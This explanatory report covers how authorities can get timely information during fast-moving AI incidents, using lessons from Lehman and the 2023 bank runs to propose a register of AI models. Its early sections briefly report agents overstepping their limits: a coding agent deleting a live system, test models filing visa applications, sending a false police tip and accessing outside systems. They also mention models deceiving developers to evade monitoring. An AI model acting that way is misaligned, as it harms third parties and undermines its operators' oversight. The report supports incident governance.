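# What real-time information authorities need during a fast-moving AI incident

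## What a fast-moving AI incident is, and where time is lost

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit people have set for it. Some incidents build up over months, but a fast-moving one runs its course in hours. Fast-moving incidents are hard for governments to handle because private companies hold the facts officials need, and the harm continues while officials collect them. An authority (a public body with a duty to respond, such as a regulator, a security agency or an emergency office) has to find out what is happening, who is being harmed and what anyone can still stop.

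Agents make speed a practical concern. An agent is an AI model that has tools and a goal, and acts over many steps without a person approving each one. The tools may be a web browser, a payment system or the means to write and run code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers train and run the most capable models, and many other companies build agents on them. An agent can work through the night, and the person who started it may not look at the results until morning.

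### Three kinds of incident

Official definitions of an AI incident disagree on whether harm must have occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the OECD's current definition, which requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, including near-misses, are classed as "AI hazards". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports the same disagreement among lawmakers. The European Union's AI Act mostly counts harm that has already happened, while California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around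 monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

A harm-only definition can leave out events that somebody must act on within hours. For example, a developer may notice that thieves have copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but be unable to see what they do with them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of escalation rules on ten incidents, and they argue that officials should hear of events like this before anybody has confirmed harm.

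Misuse, in which a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, is the most familiar kind of incident. Gomez and colleagues examined one case in which users of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour at the peak, without the consent of the people shown. Each image on its own might have fallen below the threshold for alerting anyone, so the researchers want officials to assess events with a shared cause together.

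In a malfunction, the system does its job badly without anyone intending harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests because of a faulty setting.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), a set of voluntary practices from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), gave control incidents a US federal definition. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator, the party running the agent, uses to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If a criminal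 hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the agencies regard the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. An event can qualify even if no outsider is harmed, and even if the developer is still building or testing the agent.

The agencies define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". A plausible example is an agent that tries to access a restricted system, is blocked, and stops trying.

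Their own wording is "SI control incident". President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies still write "AI". The new term covers the same systems as the old one, whereas developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

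A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident. The agencies define a cybersecurity incident by its target, which is a computer system or the information on it, and a control incident by its source, which is the AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. But an agent may also make an unauthorised payment or move machinery it should have left alone, without any computer being compromised. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that, during a test, filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Nobody had hacked the model, so a security team watching only for intruders would have had little to find.

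These categories are easier to apply after an incident than during it. As recently as May 2026, NIST's own staff were using a coarser scheme in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), which separated attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause, and put misuse and malfunction together in the second group. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was given a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient course was to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. Whether that was a malfunction or a control incident depends on what limits the operator had set, explicitly or implicitly, and people rushing to restore a service may not know. The answer affects what they should do next, because undoing one bad change may be enough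 for a malfunction, while an agent that has exceeded its limits may have done so elsewhere too.

### Who can see what

Six parties matter in most incidents: the developer of the model, the cloud host whose data centres run it, the business customer that uses it, the victim, the national authority and the authorities of other countries. They differ largely in their access to telemetry, the measurements a system sends out automatically while it runs. For an application built on a language model, *AI Trust OS* (2026) lists as telemetry step-by-step traces, usage figures, response times and, in some set-ups, the full text of inputs and outputs.

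A developer that serves its own model can log each request, the reply, the time and the account behind it. Chocron and colleagues point out that these logs do not show the actions an agent takes in the world, the tools it uses or the software the customer has wrapped around the model. Developers still tend to see danger first. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". The companies that can see a hazard forming have the least institutional incentive to report it, and those who could judge the harm cannot see what triggered it. Those who hold the evidence also may not read it. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note from the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler, covers two cases in which the party that caused the incident held the main record but reviewed it only after an unrelated event prompted it to check.

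The developer may see much less when customers rent its model through a cloud host, such as AWS's Bedrock service. Under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all inputs and outputs of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days so that software can check them for abuse. AWS staff may review what the software flags, but AWS does not pass the stored text to the developer. Certain customers can have the storage switched off until the end of 2026. The terms were different in June, when InfoQ (2026) reported on an arrangement that gave Anthropic such data, which annoyed some customers. An official who asks a developer for the record of an agent's session could therefore get a different answer depending on the month and the contract.

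The business customer knows what it asked the agent to do, and it can record what the agent did with the tools it was given. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) audits the position of a regulated company using a model it does not own. The company controls its own data and may be able to log inputs, outputs and tool calls at its own gateway. It has no access to the model or its internal traces, and the vendor may update the model without asking. Even so, a well-organised customer is the only party that can compare the agent's instructions with its actions, although in a case of misuse the customer may be the one responsible.

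Victims see only the effects of an incident, and some notice nothing. A company under attack has its own network records, but Chocron and colleagues note that these do not identify the model's vendor or the account behind the agent. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* reports that Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations' systems during tests, and that the two Anthropic managed to reach had not detected it.

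A national authority starts with less information than any of the companies. It can learn about products on the market from users, researchers and the press. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that AI systems used inside a developer produce no such signals, so officials know only what the company tells them. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors are on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Monitoring the open internet is a weak substitute. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists and favour building such monitoring, concede that it cannot on its own detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most revealing traces are proprietary.

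Authorities can have information that developers lack. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, mention state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems; national intelligence agencies and investigative journalists found them. A foreign authority may have such sources too, along with reports from victims on its own territory. But if the developer, the host and their logs are all in another country and under its law, the authority has to ask for information, and someone there has to decide whether to provide it.

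### Four delays

Because the evidence is scattered like this, responders lose time at several points between the start of an incident and the first useful step against it. In an invented example, a freight company sets an agent to clear out its old bookings overnight. At 01:00, without being told to, the agent begins cancelling other companies' live bookings on a shared platform at a rate of 200 an hour, including deliveries to hospitals.

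| Delay | Runs from | Runs to | In the example | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Onset | First alarm | At 07:00 a hospital pharmacist rings the platform about a missing delivery | 6 |
| Recognition | First alarm | Understanding | Engineers look for a software fault, and at 11:00 trace the cancellations to one agent | 4 |
| Notification | Understanding | Telling others | Lawyers settle the wording, and at 14:00 the platform tells the freight company, the developer and the regulator | 3 |
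| Decision | Others learn of it | Action | They work out who may cut off the agent, and at 16:00 the freight company does so | 2 |

At 200 cancelled bookings an hour, fifteen hours makes 3,000. The delays add up, so saving an hour at any stage prevents the same 200 cancellations, and it makes sense to work on whichever delay is easiest to shorten. Saving time matters more when the harm spreads. If the damage doubled every three hours, it would double five times before 16:00 and reach 32 times its starting level. Saving any three hours would then halve the final damage.

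The stages can also overlap. At 07:00, before it knew the cause, the platform could have frozen all cancellations, though this would have blocked some genuine ones. It could also have called the regulator to report that something was wrong. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal from August 2026, allows for a report with that little detail. Early on, responders may be able to justify saying only that something anomalous happened, and their first job is to preserve the evidence before a favoured explanation becomes the official one.

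Real incidents suggest that the early stages deserve more attention than they get. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay the police complained about passed before Anthropic detected the tip, so a stricter reporting deadline that began when the company found out would have saved days at best.

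Recognition can stall even when two parties are investigating. In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, spotted an intrusion, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its tests. According to Chocron and colleagues, attribution (establishing which system took an action and who was running it) came only when the two inquiries were connected.

### Why bank supervision is a useful source of experience

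A bank lends out most of its deposits for years, but customers may withdraw their money at any time, so the bank can never pay everyone at once. In a bank run, many depositors get scared and withdraw their money together. The bank has to sell assets quickly at poor prices, and the losses give the remaining depositors a good reason to leave too. A bank that might have survived without a run can fail within days. Bank supervisors are public officials who check that banks are sound. They read confidential figures, examine banks on site and can order changes. When a bank is failing, they help decide whether to keep it open, sell it or close it.

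During a bank run, a supervisor depends on the bank for the figures that matter, and the bank may be slow to produce them because it fears the consequences or because its own staff do not have them. Authorities facing an AI incident depend on developers, hosts and customers in much the same way.

Problems at one firm can also spread to others. Banks lend to one another and own similar assets, and depositors grow nervous about banks that resemble the one in the news. With AI, the common element is often the model. If agents at hundreds of companies run on the same model, a fault that one company reports may be present at all of them. Gomez and colleagues borrow from financial rules for this reason. The EU's digital resilience rules require financial firms to add together related IT incidents with the same root cause, and Basel II, a set of international banking standards, treats near-miss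 data as an input to managing risk.

Authorities may also have to act on incomplete evidence. If a bank supervisor waits for proof of insolvency, depositors may already have withdrawn their money, but stepping in early may cause the failure of a bank that would have survived. Ordering a pause to a widely used AI model carries a similar risk, because it also cuts off every hospital or company that relies on the model.

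The comparison with a bank run makes the position of authorities in an AI incident look better than it is, for two reasons. Bank supervisors can measure a run in money, but nobody has agreed on a unit for what an AI agent has done. Bank supervisors also have a long-standing legal right to enter a bank and read its books, and have still repeatedly lacked the figures they needed.

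## Mapping connections beforehand: what supervisors lacked in 2008

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Officials had worried about it since its smaller rival Bear Stearns collapsed in March. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) then began monitoring the investment banks on site. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010), the monitors' daily reports covered Lehman's cash, borrowing and share price. Officials therefore knew a good deal about Lehman's own condition but much less about how its failure would affect everybody else.

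### Whom Lehman owed

Most of the missing information concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Banks agreed many of these contracts privately with one other party, so no exchange had a list of them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, a chapter of the official US report on the crisis, explains that investment banks published the number and total value of their contracts but not the terms or the other parties' names. Officials could not work out whom Lehman would owe, how much, or when the payments would be due.

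Estimates differ even on how many derivatives contracts Lehman had. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, count more than 900,000 at the time of the bankruptcy. Olejnik (2012), in *Lehman Brothers' ADR Procedures for Resolving Its Derivative Contracts in Bankruptcy*, gives about 1.2 million transactions with about 6,500 counterparties (the parties on the other side). A list that circulated at the New York Fed six days before the bankruptcy showed over 1.3 million. The estimates probably differ because they use different definitions of a single contract.

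Sources also differ on how many legal entities Lehman had. Fleming and Sarkar count 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries, while Lehman itself referred to over 1,200 consolidated subsidiaries in one document. The legal structure mattered because a counterparty had a claim on the particular subsidiary that signed its contract. Creditors of three of Lehman's derivatives subsidiaries recovered their claims in full, while many other derivatives counterparties lost heavily.

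Officials knew about this gap but hesitated to close it. On 8 August Patrick Parkinson, a senior Federal Reserve economist, circulated a plan that began with finding out which of Lehman's activities could hurt others. New York Fed staff met Lehman a week later to ask about derivatives. The meeting "caused a stir", and the staff had to assure the firm that their questions were not only about Lehman. They were very reluctant to request the master agreements, which would have helped them understand the counterparties, because the request would send a "huge negative signal". By 5 September the Fed had decided to ask Lehman for the data. Lehman filed for bankruptcy ten days later.

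According to Fleming and Sarkar, Lehman's managers avoided planning for bankruptcy partly because they similarly feared that planning for it would bring it about. By one estimate, the abrupt filing cost the estate as much as $75 billion, though others dispute the derivatives portion of that loss.

If an authority asks a question for the first time during a crisis, people learn something from the fact that it is asking. Asking every firm the same question every quarter avoids this, which I think is a better reason to collect information beforehand than the hours it saves.

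Officials did have a usable map of one market. Lehman borrowed heavily through tri-party repos, which are short-term loans against securities with a clearing bank in the middle. The New York Fed's list of 9 September put these loans at $182 billion and showed that ten lenders provided 80% of the money. Officials could probably get these figures because the clearing bank kept records of both borrowers and lenders.

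### Who would fail next

AIG, an insurance group with more than $1 trillion in assets, nearly failed in the same week. One of its subsidiaries had sold large amounts of credit default swaps, contracts under which the seller pays if a borrower defaults. AIG's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, mainly oversaw savings banks. John Reich, who had led the agency, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue—no idea" what AIG's liability on the swaps was.

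Secrecy explains only part of this. AIG had disclosed the total amount of its swaps in its annual reports. The agency's examiners did a limited review in July 2007, judged the risk too small to measure and postponed a closer review. The Federal Reserve, which would have to pay for a rescue, did not supervise AIG. The GAO, the US government's audit office, found that warning signs had appeared a year before the rescue, but Fed officials said they became acutely aware of AIG's decline only in September 2008.

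Late on Friday 12 September, a New York Fed official told colleagues that AIG's obligations were concentrated among the largest international banks. Some European banks were also holding less capital because they had bought AIG's protection, and they would need more capital if AIG failed. The Fed offered AIG an $85 billion loan the following Tuesday, so it had four days to find out who depended on AIG and decide what to do.

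Lehman's failure also hit the Reserve Primary Fund, which few people would have put near the top of a list of Lehman's creditors. It was a money market fund, a type of fund that invests in short-term debt and aims to keep each share worth exactly one dollar. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, it held $785 million of Lehman's securities. InvestmentNews' *Huge money market fund ‘breaks the buck’* gives its total assets on 12 September as $62.6 billion, so the Lehman holding was about 1.25% of the fund.

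If every investor had stayed, writing that holding down to zero would have left each share worth about 98.7 cents. But investors who asked for their money early enough were due a full dollar, so the loss fell on fewer shares. The fund valued those remaining shares at 97 cents on 16 September. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that investors also pulled out of other funds known to have lent to Lehman.

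The fund was in danger because it could not afford even a small loss, although it would have ranked low in a table of Lehman's creditors ordered by loss relative to assets. A useful map has to show how much disruption each party can tolerate as well as how large its connection is.

### The diagnosis and the repairs

The G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, to find out what information had been missing. Their 2009 report, *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps*, argued that policymakers had been unprepared for events in areas that the statistics covered poorly, though it did not blame the crisis on bad statistics.

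Two of those areas bear directly on mapping connections. The first is the links between large institutions across borders, which existing data did not capture. The second is "crowded trades", the report's term for many large institutions holding the same kind of asset or borrowing from the same lenders. These institutions can get into trouble together even if they have no contracts with one another. Some useful figures, including data on banks' cross-border exposures, also arrived too late to help, according to the report.

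Its 20 recommendations became the Data Gaps Initiative. One proposed a common template for the largest institutions to report their exposures to different markets and sectors, with a draft due by the end of 2010. Others called for wider reporting of cross-border lending and better data on credit default swaps. The IMF and FSB warned that the work would take several years, cost money and face obstacles from confidentiality laws. When the FSB's *Implementation Progress Report* (2011) came out, national authorities still ranked connections between institutions among their highest priorities.

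A simpler fix was the legal entity identifier, a unique code for every company that takes part in financial transactions, which the G20 called for in November 2011. Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017) illustrates the benefit with two banking groups, one with 3,500 subsidiaries and the other with 8,000, which makes 28 million possible pairs. If each subsidiary uses its own names for the others, somebody has to match those names before adding up what one group owes the other. If each subsidiary has a single code linked to its parent, a computer can calculate the total.

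In a speech called *Towards a common financial language*, Haldane (2012), then at the Bank of England, compared the identifier to codes on packets of medicine. Before packets had individual codes, a manufacturer that found a defect had to recall every packet of that drug, which disrupted supply and frightened patients. Now a code can record the batch and each place the packet has been, so the manufacturer can recall only the defective packets.

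The United States also created an Office of Financial Research in its Treasury in 2010 to gather and standardise data for regulators. New laws there and in Europe required firms to report their derivatives to trade repositories, central databases that regulators can search. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, issued 14 principles known as BCBS 239. Eleven apply to banks, which should be able to add up their risks quickly and accurately, including in a crisis. The largest banks had three years to comply.

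### How well the repairs worked

Collecting the data was easier than using it. In the US, some firms began reporting swaps to repositories at the start of 2013. By March that year, Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the derivatives regulator (the CFTC), was calling the data "not usable in its current form", according to Compliance Week's *Big data is the commission's biggest problem*. Staff could not find the JPMorgan trader nicknamed the "London Whale" in it, even though his positions had been large enough to move the market and had lost the bank billions of dollars in 2012.

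A year later the CFTC was still struggling with its swap data. In *Disruptive Data*, O'Malia (2014) blamed the reporting rules for not specifying standard fields or formats. Firms described similar trades in different ways, and the four repositories checked submissions inconsistently. To examine the data, staff had to log in to each repository and scroll through 200 or more columns for each swap. Two economists worked full-time to produce a single weekly report. One repository was handling 60 million messages a week. The CFTC was still negotiating an agreement to use the Office of Financial Research's expertise.

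The record on BCBS 239 is also poor. In its latest assessment, from 2023, the Basel Committee found only two of 31 global banks fully compliant, seven years after the deadline. *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) adds that no principle was fully implemented at every bank. The banks' average score rose by 0.03 on a four-point scale between 2019 and 2022. The Basel Committee (2023) said that all the banks had more work to do, even if only to maintain the compliance they had reached.

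The Basel Committee's January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, gives no new count but says that producing an accurate report at short notice remains a "significant hurdle" for some banks, particularly in a crisis. It suggests that banks practise producing such reports in good times. The continuing difficulty is worrying because banks failed at the same task in 2008, and they are among the best-resourced companies in the world.

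However, full compliance is a demanding standard, and a bank that falls short on one principle can still answer most of a supervisor's questions. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that authorities should agree on names and fields before they collect data and regularly try to answer a real question with the data they have. The CFTC agreed on names and fields late, but it did try to answer a real question when it searched its data for the London Whale.

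### A register for AI

The equivalent for AI would be a register that an authority compiles before anything goes wrong. It would record which models are running and where, who relies on them, and whom to call. Each entry should help someone make a decision in the first hour or so of an incident.

| Entry | What it records | What officials could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | Every version in use, including unreleased ones, with a unique code and start and end dates | Whether the version involved is still running |
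| Hosts | The companies and data centres running each version, and what logs they keep for how long | Who can cut it off, and who holds evidence that may soon expire |
| Critical customers | Hospitals, power companies, banks and others that rely on each version, and how long they can manage without it | Who would suffer if somebody stopped it |
| Shared components | Software that many agents depend on, such as a connector to email or payment systems | Who else may have the same fault |
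| Contacts | A named person at each organisation who can take decisions, and a deputy, with numbers that work at night | Whom to ring |

Like the code on a packet of medicine, the version code would let officials trace a fault to one version and leave the others running. If they knew only that the fault was in one of a developer's models, the cautious response would be to stop all of that developer's models, along with the hospital and bank systems that depend on them. The developer would have to attach the code to each reply so that customers could tell which version they were using. Codes for individual agents raise separate problems, since one model may power thousands of them.

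The register should also include unreleased models and developers' own tests, because outsiders are unlikely to notice problems with either. Some of the 2026 incidents arose from tests that would not have appeared on a list of products on sale.

The column for critical customers should record how long each can cope without the model, because the size of an exposure can understate the danger, as it did with the Reserve Primary Fund's 1.25% holding of Lehman debt. Two hospitals could have identical monthly bills for the same model, but one may use it to draft letters and barely notice a day without it, while the other may use it to check prescriptions and need a replacement within the hour.

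Shared components are the AI version of a crowded trade. Two companies may use models from different developers, have no dealings with each other and still use the same connector to their payment systems. A fault in the connector would affect both. If the register listed only models, the two incidents would look unrelated to officials.

AI is harder to map than banking in one respect, because its connections can change faster. A derivative may last for years, but a customer can switch AI models by changing a setting, and some software chooses a model for each request. Models whose weights anyone can download are even harder to map because nobody knows everyone who is running them, even if the register lists the models themselves.

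### Which parts exist in 2026

European finance has gone furthest in mapping these connections. The EU's digital resilience rules require each bank, insurer and other financial firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, including subcontractors that support important services. Firms identify each supplier by a legal entity identifier or an official European company number, so supervisors can combine the registers. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisory authorities used the registers to name 19 suppliers as critical to the sector. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

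That is progress on hosts and critical customers, though only for one sector. It may also miss some dependence on AI. If a bank uses a model through a cloud service, its contract is with the cloud company, and supervisors will see only the host unless the bank records the model's developer as a subcontractor. The FSB reported in October 2025 that financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use, and it treated reliance on a few suppliers as one of the main vulnerabilities.

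Authorities have less information about the models themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model passes a set amount of training compute, or after it learns that the model will. The Commission then learns that a large model exists, but not which versions are running where. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Those summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model, but they don't list which models are currently running.

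Different bodies hold these records and share no identifier for a model, so an official in a hurry could not easily combine them. The CFTC was in a similar position in 2013, though much less data has piled up in incompatible formats this time. Agreeing on an identifier for model versions now would take less work than adding one later.

### Cost, stale entries and spies

A register of everything would be expensive, and the banks' experience suggests that it would never be finished. A few people could maintain the part about models, which would have 200 entries if ten developers each had 20 versions in use. Most of the expense would come from listing customers. An authority could include only organisations where losing a model for a day would endanger lives or interrupt an essential service, and ask the regulators of hospitals, power companies and banks to identify them. That would leave out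 many businesses that would suffer, including the freight company in the earlier example. I think this is acceptable, because officials will not have time to call every business anyway.

Stale entries are a more serious problem. A register that wrongly shows a hospital as unaffected could lead someone to cut off a system that patients need. Developers already know when they start and stop serving a version, so they could send that information automatically. Hosts and contacts change less often, but a wrong phone number could delay officials during an incident. The authority could test a few numbers each month by ringing them at night without warning. Customers' entries would go out of date fastest, and each should show when somebody last checked it. An official who sees that an entry was last checked eight months ago can ring the hospital before acting on it.

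The register would also be a target for spies. A hostile state could use it to find the component whose failure would disrupt the most hospitals, and a competitor could learn which models a developer has not released. Finance has a partial solution, which is to make legal entity identifiers public but keep banks' positions confidential. An authority could likewise publish codes for released models and shared components but restrict the lists of customers. Sector regulators could each hold their own list, so that one theft would not expose them all. Somebody would then have to combine the lists during an incident, which takes time and may fail unless the regulators have practised it.

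This trade-off is hardest for unreleased models. For these, the authority could hold only a code for each model, the name of its host, and a contact who can be reached at night. The developer would keep the description of what the model can do and hand it over when an incident made it necessary. Someone who stole these records would still learn how many such models exist and who hosts them. Officials would begin an incident knowing less than they might like, but they would know that the model existed and whom to ask about it.

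## Tracking a run by the hour: what supervisors saw in March 2023

A register lets officials know where to look, but they also need to see what is happening there. In March 2023, American bank supervisors had to follow two bank runs, each of which did most of its damage in a day or less. The supervisors had the right to read the banks' books, but they asked one bank for reliable figures all weekend and could not get them.

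### Silicon Valley Bank, 8 to 10 March

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. US deposit insurance generally covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, and about 94% of SVB's deposits were above that limit. SVB had put much of this money into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Customers with millions at stake had good reason to withdraw their money early if they began to doubt the bank.

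On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold a large block of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise about $2 billion from investors. The same day, Silvergate, a Californian bank known for its cryptocurrency customers, announced that it was closing down. The credit rating agency Moody's downgraded SVB a few hours later. According to the FDIC (2023), the federal agency that insures deposits and takes over failed banks, SVB's shares crashed when the market opened on Thursday, and panic spread by text message and social media.

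By the end of Thursday, customers had asked to withdraw about $42 billion. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts this at almost a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. Requests for another $100 billion were pending when California's bank regulator closed SVB on Friday morning. In two days, customers had tried to withdraw about 85% of the deposits.

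If Thursday's requests had arrived evenly over ten hours, they would have come to $4.2 billion an hour. At that rate, a figure that took a supervisor three hours to obtain would have been out of date by more than $12 billion.

### Which figures reached the supervisors

The Federal Reserve supervised SVB together with the California regulator. From January 2022, the bank had to file a detailed monthly liquidity report with the Federal Reserve. Liquidity is the cash a bank has, or can raise quickly, to meet its payments. SVB also had to run its own liquidity stress tests every quarter. The table shows how recent the figures from each main data source could have been during the run.

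| Source | How often | Newest figures possible on Thursday 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| Call report, the standard public return on a bank's finances | Quarterly | 31 December |
| Detailed liquidity report | Monthly | End of February |
| Federal Reserve's balance-sheet survey, which covers only a sample of banks | Weekly | Wednesday 8 March |
| Records of payments between banks | Continuous | That minute |

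None of the scheduled reports could have shown Thursday's withdrawals before Friday. Supervisors had to rely on the bank for a forecast. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review attributes the estimate of $100 billion in withdrawals on Friday to the bank's management.

Relying on the bank did little harm in this case because the numbers were so large that SVB would have been unable to pay even if the forecast had been wrong by $30 billion. A rough figure is good enough when a large error wouldn't change the conclusion, and officials in an AI incident could save time by first asking how accurate a figure has to be.

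### Collateral in the wrong place

A bank that is short of cash can borrow against its securities instead of selling them. The Federal Reserve makes such loans through its discount window, and the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are lenders owned by their member banks, offer similar ones. Before lending, either lender has to value the assets, take control of them and check that nobody else has a prior claim. Unless a bank has arranged this in advance, it may not be able to borrow in time to make its payments that evening, even if it owns billions in sound securities.

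In November 2021 supervisors found that SVB's emergency funding plan gave it too little capacity to turn its reserve of liquid assets into cash. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the bank had only partly fixed this when it failed. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a US research organisation, puts more of the blame on the lenders, arguing that the Federal Home Loan Bank's and the Federal Reserve's procedures were too slow for SVB's needs. It also questions whether the bank was short of collateral.

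Having collateral in place would probably not have prevented SVB's failure, but it would have made the bank's closure less disruptive, according to a summary of the Federal Reserve's review by the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics (2023).

Evidence can be out of reach in the same way during an AI incident. A cloud host may have the logs that would identify an agent, but if its lawyers must first decide whether it can release them, officials will not see them that night.

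### Signature Bank's shifting figures

Signature Bank, in New York, had $110 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It mainly served mid-sized companies but also took deposits from cryptocurrency firms, and about 90% of its deposits were uninsured. The FDIC and New York State's Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervised it jointly.

At noon on Friday 10 March, Signature's president was still rejecting examiners' concerns about those deposits. The run began that afternoon and sped up after news of SVB's closure. *Statement of Adrienne A. Harris* (Harris, 2023), her Senate testimony as head of the DFS, describes 1,600 withdrawal requests worth $18.6 billion within hours. That was 20% of the bank's deposits and ten times a normal day's withdrawals.

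According to the FDIC, Signature's managers struggled at first to work out how much they needed to borrow, and they approached the Federal Home Loan Bank too late in the day. Signature had already pledged its collateral there and had no arrangement for pledging it to the Federal Reserve. The Home Loan Bank agreed to let the Federal Reserve's claim come first, and the New York Fed lent $5.6 billion late that night. The Federal Reserve also kept its payment system open until 11:30 p.m. instead of 7 p.m., which gave Signature time to send 692 payments worth about $14 billion. Roughly 1,000 requests, worth $4.6 billion, had to wait until Monday.

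Supervisors then had the weekend to decide whether Signature could safely open on Monday. They needed to know how much cash it could raise by then and how much its customers had asked to withdraw. On Saturday afternoon the bank would not commit to a time to send the figures, so supervisors set a deadline of 4 p.m. The first data arrived at 4:44 p.m. and were incomplete. A full liquidity plan came at noon on Sunday.

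| When | Signature's figure | Why supervisors doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday noon | $3 billion of withdrawals waiting | The DFS calculated $4.6 billion from the bank's own information |
| Saturday evening | $1.6 to $2.3 billion waiting | By Sunday evening the bank's estimate was $7.4 to $7.9 billion |
| Saturday, until 10 p.m. | More than $5 billion of securities free to pledge | On a call at 10 p.m. the bank cut this to $900 million without explanation |
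| Over the weekend | $5 billion of new deposits due from one virtual currency company | The company told the DFS that the sum was about half that, and would not arrive before Tuesday |
| Sunday, noon to 3:09 p.m. | Four liquidity plans, each with a different list of available cash | They counted on loans against property that the New York Fed would need weeks to assess |

Customers kept submitting withdrawal requests over the weekend, so even a correct total would have risen. But nothing that happened on Saturday night explains why $4 billion of securities dropped out of the estimate. In February, examiners had already questioned how Signature reported its pledged securities, and the bank had to correct its year-end return by several billion dollars. *The NYSDFS Report on the Failure of Signature Bank*, on bankregblog, quotes the state's finding that the New York Fed repeatedly told the other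 supervisors it did not trust Signature's numbers.

The FDIC mostly blames poor preparation. Signature had no well-tested plan for a sudden loss of cash, so its managers could not work out the bank's position in time. This is worse for supervisors than concealment would have been, because a legal power to demand information is little help when the firm does not have it.

The errors were also large enough to decide the outcome. By Sunday the DFS could count on $4.27 billion for Monday morning, and the FDIC's best case was $3 billion. Neither would have covered the $7.4 to $7.9 billion of known withdrawals, and supervisors thought Signature should prepare for about $11 billion more. If they had accepted the original figure of $5 billion in securities and Signature's projected total of $6 billion in new deposits, those two sources alone would have covered the known withdrawals. The DFS closed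 the bank at about 5:30 p.m. on Sunday. Harris cites the lack of reliable data and the lack of a credible plan for opening on Monday among the reasons.

The most useful checks came from outside the bank. The DFS happened to regulate the virtual currency company, so it could ask about the promised deposit. The New York Fed knew which collateral it would accept. In an AI incident, an authority could similarly check a developer's account with the cloud host or an affected customer, provided it already knows whom to contact.

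### What the payment system recorded

Payment instructions can show a bank run before anyone outside the bank notices it. *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) describes the 1984 run on Continental Illinois, when the lobby was calm while staff in the wire room watched withdrawal orders arrive one after another. Large companies were already moving money electronically then, so the speed of the 2023 runs was not entirely new.

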